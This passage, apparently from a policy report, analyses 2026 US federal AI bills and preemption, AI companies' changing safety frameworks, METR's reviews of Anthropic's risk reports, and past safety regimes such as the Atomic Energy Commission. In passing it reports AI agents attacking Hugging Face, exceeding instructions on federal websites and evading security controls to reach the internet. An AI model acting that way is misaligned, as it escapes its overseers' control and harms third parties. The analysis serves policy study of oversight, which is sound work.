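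In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from creating, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. CAISI's powers would also lapse three years after enactment, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

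Few people other than the bill's sponsors were happy with the draft. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". A House Democratic commission on AI complained that the bill did not meet the enormity of the moment, and Bullock asked in reply which bill did. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked much of the draft but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime".

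### What "specifically regulating" would mean in court

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure which state laws it would preempt. Some commentators thought it covered only the three frontier laws and others like them. Bullock doubted that a court would agree, because of how judges have read similar phrases.

The broadest wording in common use covers state laws "relating to" a subject, which includes any law that has a connection with the subject or even refers to it. At the narrow end, the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, displaces a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email. A judge applying those words looks at the text of the state law. "Specifically regulating" falls between the two, and Bullock thought judges would probably look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of its wording.

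He relied partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding to the rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and defended the ban as a rule about selling meat. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, any state could avoid the federal clause by writing its slaughterhouse rules as sales bans.

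Courts could apply the same reasoning to AI laws. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas. The law regulates what companies offer the public, and the draft exempted laws on "post-deployment activities". If a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, the law probably survives. But if the only realistic way to comply is to train the model differently, a court following *Harris* could treat the law as regulating development and set it aside.

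On this reading, the clause would displace much more than frontier safety laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly void parts of a Texas law that prohibits developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. The clause would also void the weaker law Colorado had passed only weeks earlier to replace its AI Act. He was unsure about state laws on children's use of chatbots, such as Idaho's, because retraining might be the only way for operators to comply.

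Bullock proposed "one-to-one preemption" instead. Congress would displace state rules only on subjects where it had written federal ones, so federal audits would replace state audits and federal incident reports would replace state ones. He called this a very reasonable compromise and thought most safety groups would then support the bill or at least stop fighting it. He judged that the bill as drafted would do more harm than good. He worried most about laws that had not been written yet, because states had found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the draft might fix a 2026 framework in place while the models it governed kept improving.

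### From ceiling to floor

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that kept only the frontier provisions. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. One of the Democratic sponsors, Scott Peters, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier. Opponents of SB 1047 often said that Congress should act instead, and Peters, at least, did sponsor a federal bill. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters praised the bill's uniform standards, and another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it imperfect but said the country needed one that could pass.

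The preemption clause was now close to what Bullock had asked for. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. They could still pass general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI, so Idaho's chatbot law would not have been preempted. The summary referred to "new" duties but also said the clause was aimed at laws California, New York and Illinois had already passed, so a court might have had to decide whether existing laws survived. It gave no expiry date for the clause, which in June had been set to last three years.

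Other changes went in both directions. The July bill sorted developers into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI over three years:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a framework; yearly compliance audit |
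| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also continuous outside assessment of whether precautions are adequate |

The bill would require a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and billions from investors to publish a framework, which SB 53 does not. But it would drop the June draft's requirement that a company with $2 billion in revenue have an auditor judge whether its precautions were adequate. A new Commerce official could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would let an official who disliked the law exempt companies from it. The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds, and without that power, extending the law to smaller companies would take an act of Congress.

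Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. In the $10 billion version of the two-firm example, safety work was worthwhile only if the penalty exceeded $2.2 billion, and a single continuing violation would take about six years to cost that much. ARI complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees now had no channel for reporting violations.

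The bill also partly closed the gap Bullock had found in the audits. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A company with poor precautions would still face no obvious consequence if its model posed no imminent danger. Precautions would be "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $5 billion in benefits would pass even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $1 billion.

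One-to-one preemption did not win over Democrats. It limits how many subjects a federal law can override state law on, but states still can't set stricter rules on those subjects. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, two House Democrats working on a rival bill, said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of preemption, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). On 16 September, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate's leaders for binding standards written by the government. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), also said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

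Trahan gave way on 19 November. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, she published a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later. The update uses floor preemption, so stronger state laws would stand.

### Who decides that a state law is stronger

Someone has to compare the two laws, which is not always easy. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one, but the federal law might combine a 15-day deadline with thorough audits while the state law combines a 72-hour deadline with superficial ones. If a judge compares the laws as a whole, the state law may count as weaker and be preempted, including its stricter deadline. If the judge compares them one provision at a time, the 72-hour deadline survives and companies answer to both governments.

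Some state and federal laws differ in kind. A state might order developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests while the federal regulator wants them kept secret because they could help an attacker. Each government would describe its own rule as more protective.

Courts would normally settle such questions after a company sued or refused to comply. That can take years, and in Colorado the challengers got enforcement stopped long before any ruling on the merits. Congress can instead let an agency decide, which gives companies a quicker and more uniform answer. Under the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, for example, a bank or a state can ask the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to determine whether a state law protects consumers better, and the Bureau can also do so on its own. For AI, however, the obvious agency is the Commerce Department, which Trump had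 already told to list "onerous" state AI laws. A department hostile to state laws could rule against them one by one until the federal minimum was again the most a state could require.

The safest wording for the states would override a state law only when a company could not obey both it and the federal law. Judges could apply that test without ranking the laws. Supporters of a single standard would reasonably object that it keeps every extra state requirement, including those that add cost but no safety.

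### The accord, the Force and a stalled Congress

By September 2026, Congress had little time left to pass anything that year. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, counted about eight working weeks for the Senate and six for the House at the start of the month, most of them after the midterms. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to propose a compulsory "kill switch" for AI, Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

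*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so such a block is little evidence of how a majority would vote.

Trump, meanwhile, was inconsistent on AI safety. Early in September he dismissed warnings about it as a "hoax". On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" and promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On 29 September he signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent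 committee to review the auditors' findings.

In early October the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 4 December the Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Illinois, the only state to require audits, gave developers until 2028.

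Anthropic was also circulating its own bill, and Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. The government had made such a decision against Anthropic in June, which gave the company a reason to want limits on the government's power, though a firm could want clear legal limits without wanting weak rules.

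In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce those proposed in the autumn.

### Three bills compared

Beyer and Jacobs published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's revision, and had a discussion draft ready by early December. Their Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is from Utah, where the White House had helped kill a state frontier bill in February. She said the act would leave room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

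All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, are these:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Trahan, Democrat | Schiff, Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican |
| **What a model must satisfy** | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator must approve it before release | Standards set by the government |
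| **Who tests it** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| **When they test it** | During outside assessments | Before release | Before release, and before the company uses it internally |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because government staff would do the testing and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Testing before internal use also matters, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test, before any release. A licensing system that applies only at release could miss a similar escape.

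It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or how much companies put into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's simulation, which used hypothetical inputs, a shared limit on research did better than required safety spending, which suggests why this clause could matter more than another round of reports. Developers will probably fight this clause hardest because it would burden them most.

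The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, when a new president who had no part in negotiating the bill would take office and decide how to carry them out.

MONITOR would give the regulator the clearest control over developers, since they couldn't sell a model without approval. But a regulator with too few experts would either delay every model or approve every model without proper review. The FRONTIER Act would require less of the government, which officials who don't yet know what a good standard looks like may prefer, but it would leave more to the auditors and the companies that choose them.

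Floor preemption makes each of these bills better for the states but harder to pass, because developers would take on federal duties without getting a single set of rules in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said there would be no compromise with Maria Cantwell, the senator in line to chair the Commerce Committee, until she took preemption seriously. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws. The Democrats will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Trahan is already having this difficulty. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July bill, has not formally joined the revision, although the two are still talking.

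A strong federal floor might produce much of the uniformity companies want, since a state has little reason to write its own audit law when a good federal one exists. Most states have not regulated frontier AI even without a federal floor.

### Discretion or statute

From June to December 2026, the executive branch did far more than Congress to constrain frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The executive branch can act faster without a statute. The Super Intelligence Force set its deadline for auditors within about two months of its launch, while the July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days just to write the rules for licensing auditors. Officials can also respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw, as was roughly the case in June.

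But a president can abandon such a policy as quickly as he adopted it, and nobody else can block him. Within four months, Trump's administration offered voluntary reviews, forced a company to withdraw its best public model, promised never to hinder the industry, and signed a safety accord with it. Bullock expected that without new legislation, the executive branch and its security agencies would handle AI risks haphazardly, case by case, and increasingly as security matters. A company that cannot tell what will get its model banned may put its effort into staying on good terms with the White House, which does not make the model safer.

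Voluntary promises have a legal weakness too. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed that companies should slow down. Within days four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A company that slows down because a statute requires it has a much better defence. A statute also applies to developers that haven't signed any voluntary commitment. Schiff made this argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he welcomed the companies' interest in independent monitors but wanted a law requiring every developer to have them.

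Whether a statute is a better choice than an accord depends on its chance of passing. To take invented figures, if an accord has a 25 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, because the president loses interest or a large company withdraws, it has about a 24 per cent chance of lasting five years. A statute that Congress had a 5 per cent chance of severely weakening or repealing each year would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting as long. But if the statute had only a 30 per cent chance of passing, the chance of enacting it and keeping it for five years would be 23 per cent, no better than the accord's. Someone who expects Congress to stay deadlocked might therefore settle for an accord. Advocates can pursue both, unless legislators take the accord as a reason to stop working on a statute.

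Even a statute leaves officials plenty of discretion. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed but not required the Commerce Secretary to suspend a dangerous model, and a licensing official under MONITOR could approve everything. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

The July bill did limit how the Secretary could act. He would have had to justify an order at a hearing if the company asked for one. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless he made a fresh finding of danger. No other federal official could have restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out a repeat of the Fable 5 ban on those grounds, although an administration could still have used export controls by giving a different reason. Courts would also have been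 less likely to strike down the government's power to restrict a model.

The July bill also let state attorneys general sign up to receive companies' audit and incident reports, and to sue for the federal penalties themselves. If a later administration stopped enforcing the law, California's attorney general could have kept enforcing it, a power that no executive order can give a state.

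## Safety rules that AI companies set for themselves, 2023 to 2026

No American law yet requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model unless the developer has promised to do so. For now, such promises are also the closest existing evidence of how safety rules would fare inside a single joint project. In both cases, one organisation writes the rules, applies them and judges whether it has followed them, and the people who might want to slow the work usually report to people who want it finished.

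The comparison between companies and a single joint project is imperfect because companies have competitors and investors. If a company delays a model, a rival can overtake it and hire its staff, and its shareholders may complain. A joint project would have no domestic competitors, though it might have foreign ones, and governments would probably fund it. Some of the changes companies have made to their rules would therefore make little sense in a joint project, but others could happen in any organization.

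### Who can change the rules

AI companies restrain themselves mainly by publishing a safety framework, having committees review risky decisions, putting a nonprofit or trust in control, and giving someone the power to stop a release. OpenAI's framework is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast it has changed |
|---|---|---|
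| **Safety framework** | OpenAI's leadership; Anthropic's board, after consulting its trust | Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months |
| **OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee** | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Set up in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member; independent of him by September |
| **Control by a nonprofit or trust** | OpenAI's board, if two state attorneys general do not object; a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders | OpenAI's restructuring took ten months |
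| **Power to stop a release** | The chief executive and board at each company; also the committee at OpenAI | Whoever holds it can use it, or decline to, in a day |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

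The frameworks are the easiest to change. Anthropic kept the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for almost thirteen months, from September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, 134 days after version 3.0. Frequent revision doesn't have to mean weaker rules, since nobody writing in 2023 could have planned for agents that break into other companies. But Anthropic needed no outside approval for any of these versions, whereas even a small amendment to SB 53 needs a majority in both houses of California's legislature and the governor's signature.

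### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

In 2023 OpenAI had, on paper, one of the strongest internal checks in the industry. A nonprofit board controlled the company, owed no duty to its investors and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

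The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anybody stay. That matters for any safety rule that relies on a board overruling a popular leader. It is less clear whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors were defending their ability to oversee the company, even if no particular product alarmed them.

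In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware took an interest, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 removed the caps on investors' profits, so profits above those caps no longer go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

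Investors gained a lot from this, but some of the safety rules also became firmer. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that the Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission. OpenAI had made similar promises before, but it could have withdrawn them on its own. If the committee ever stopped an important model, it would still face the same staff and investors as the 2023 board did.

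### Two rules that came to depend on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It made no exception based on what competitors did. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect on 15 April 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards."

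OpenAI attached conditions to adjusting its rules. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The policy has some logic, because once anybody can get help with a pathogen from an unguarded model, a second model with moderate safeguards adds less danger than it would have before.

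Several companies could reason this way at once. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, two companies are at 90 and 80, and a third releases a dangerous model at 20. Each of the first two could then drop to 21 without breaking its own rules, because it would still be more protective than the third. The least careful company would have come close to setting the standard for all of them. Whether this happens depends on how honestly each company assesses the overall risk, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

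The same update also tightened some rules. According to The Decoder, OpenAI promised to publish Safeguards Reports on how well its protections work, alongside its existing reports on what its models can do. However, Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for disinformation had gone from compulsory to voluntary, and The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

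Anthropic's change was larger. Its original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. In a description quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

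Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Time magazine, which reviewed the new policy, reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

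Firm A has the same complaint in the two-firm example when it does the safety work alone and earns 12. The complaint is fair, but the original promise was valuable mainly because it applied even when keeping it was expensive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

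Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. California's legislators had made much the same exchange when they moved from SB 1047 to SB 53. Anthropic's change is a dilution by the tests for amendments, because it requires the company to stop in fewer situations. Anyone who thought Anthropic would never have kept the original promise may still consider the change an improvement.

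### What outside reviewers found

The main outside reviewer of the new reports is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to update the published version afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

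In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of that rating on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

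A risk that is low because the models have limited ability will not stay low as they improve. On 5 November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had updated since its previous report.

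The terms of these reviews matter as much as the findings. For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it removed nothing. The reviewers kept their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic shared a lot of other private data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. The outside check therefore became stronger within weeks, but the terms were set by agreement, so Anthropic could presumably offer worse ones next time. An auditor under the Illinois law will at least have a right to see the unredacted documents.

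### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

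Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

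Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to protect technical secrets even from a friendly evaluator, and it may also enforce secrecy more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, a researcher who is unsure what the rules allow will probably tell METR less. SB 53 offers little help, because it protects reports to officials and to people inside the company with authority over the matter, but not conversations with a private evaluator.

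### The promises to slow down

The researchers' letter also urged OpenAI to keep a promise it had made a month earlier. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind since the summer because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

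Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their commitments were narrower. Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic undertook only the first by itself, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common limits on speed would need the other companies' cooperation, and some of those limits would need government help because of competition law. The last step would need China's cooperation. Altman promised evaluators similar access, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

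OpenAI stopped training its latest models about two weeks later, its second halt in three months. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributed the halt to an internal model that got around security controls to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the company to judge when that condition is met.

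On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work, and he set out principles for legislation. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

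Anthropic's delay was a real concession. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted it and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the article also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that moves at double speed for 46 weeks and makes no progress for six still gets 77 per cent further in a year than it would have at its earlier speed.

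Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It proposed that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Suppose a developer trains such a model every 90 days and can't begin the next without the last one's help. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would stretch it to 180. Some of the gap between 14 and 90 days may reflect caution about an experiment, but much of it probably reflects the competitive disadvantage of slowing down before other developers do.

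Critics faulted the promises for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader benefits from a law that keeps every company in its current position, but if it alone slows down, its rivals have time to catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the promised steps far too small. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and would pause research now while seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

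### What competition explains

OpenAI's clause about less careful developers would have no purpose in a world with one developer. Competitive pressure could also explain why Anthropic removed its pause commitment, and the company's later conduct supports that reading. It slowed down in the autumn, when by Karpf's account it was ahead, which is roughly the condition that the February policy set. Anthropic had never announced a pause while the commitment was in force, but it delayed training nine months after dropping it. Its lead and the summer's incidents seem to have mattered more than its policy's requirements.

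A national project would still face some of this pressure. Amodei already cites foreign governments as well as OpenAI when he argues against pausing, and a project's director could make the same argument just as easily. It might even be harder to resist if ministers had created the project to beat China.

Other problems would arise even without a rival. Developers have to set a risk threshold before they see the model it will apply to, and the threshold will often look wrong once the model exists. The people who then decide whether to change it have usually spent years working towards that model. METR doubted Anthropic's evidence partly because misalignment is hard to measure, and a monopoly would not make it easier to measure. A single project would probably have more secrets than OpenAI, so disputes like the one over the three researchers could become more common and be reported in less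 detail.

During OpenAI's board crisis, Microsoft's job offer gave the company's staff somewhere to go together. Staff at a consolidated project might have no such alternative, but they could still refuse to work under a new director, and a government that had spent billions could still prefer the previous director.

Competition also strengthened some rules. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, and those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei has an interest in believing this, but Altman matched the promise on evaluators within hours, and rules rarely spread between legislatures that fast. A single project would lack this pressure because it would have no competitors.

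### What state law adds

According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 made the frameworks partly enforceable, because California can now seek to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

A developer can still weaken its framework as easily as before SB 53, though the change is now more visible. It must publish a significantly altered framework within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

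A company can also make its more ambitious promises harder to enforce by leaving them out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, California would probably have to argue that the company had misled the public, which is harder than showing that it skipped a required step. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November, and they could sue if false statements about safety cost them money. They are less likely to sue if the company skipped a safety measure and profited from it.

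The promises made in the autumn have the weakest legal footing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise its new steps over time. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait into its compliance framework, California could fine it for using a new model before the wait ended, at least until it published a version of the framework without the wait.

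## How earlier single projects kept or lost their safety rules

Competition explains part of what happened to AI companies' safety rules. But governments have also run dangerous technology through organisations with no domestic competitor, and some of those lost their safety rules too. Organisations without a domestic competitor include the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power; the US Navy's reactor programme, which powers submarines and aircraft carriers; NASA, which flew the space shuttle; CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider and that some proposals take as a model for a joint AI project; and ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor with funding from seven partners.

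| | Who set the safety rules | Who could waive them | Main pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AEC, 1954–1974** | The AEC | The AEC | Its duty to help the industry grow | Congress abolished it |
| **Naval reactors** | The programme's technical staff, under its director | The same staff | The Navy's need for ships | No reported reactor accident |
| **Space shuttle** | NASA | Shuttle managers | Launch schedule and budget | Two accidents killed 14 astronauts |
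| **CERN's collider** | CERN, with France and Switzerland on radiation | CERN, within those agreements | A nearly finished machine | It started after two favourable reviews |
| **ITER** | French law and the French regulator | The regulator | Cost and delay | The regulator refused to let assembly begin |

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulating, writes in *Our History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

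That was a reasonable aim, since some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. But the same five commissioners were also responsible for the industry's growth. Suppose an emergency cooling system costs $50 million per plant and prevents expected harm worth $60 million. An agency that only regulates would require it, but one that also promotes the industry might add $20 million to the cost, for the plants that utilities would no longer order, and decide not to require it.

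During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, according to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters presumably saw that an industry with a distrusted regulator would struggle to build plants. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974. The following January, the new NRC took over regulation, and the new Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion until it became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

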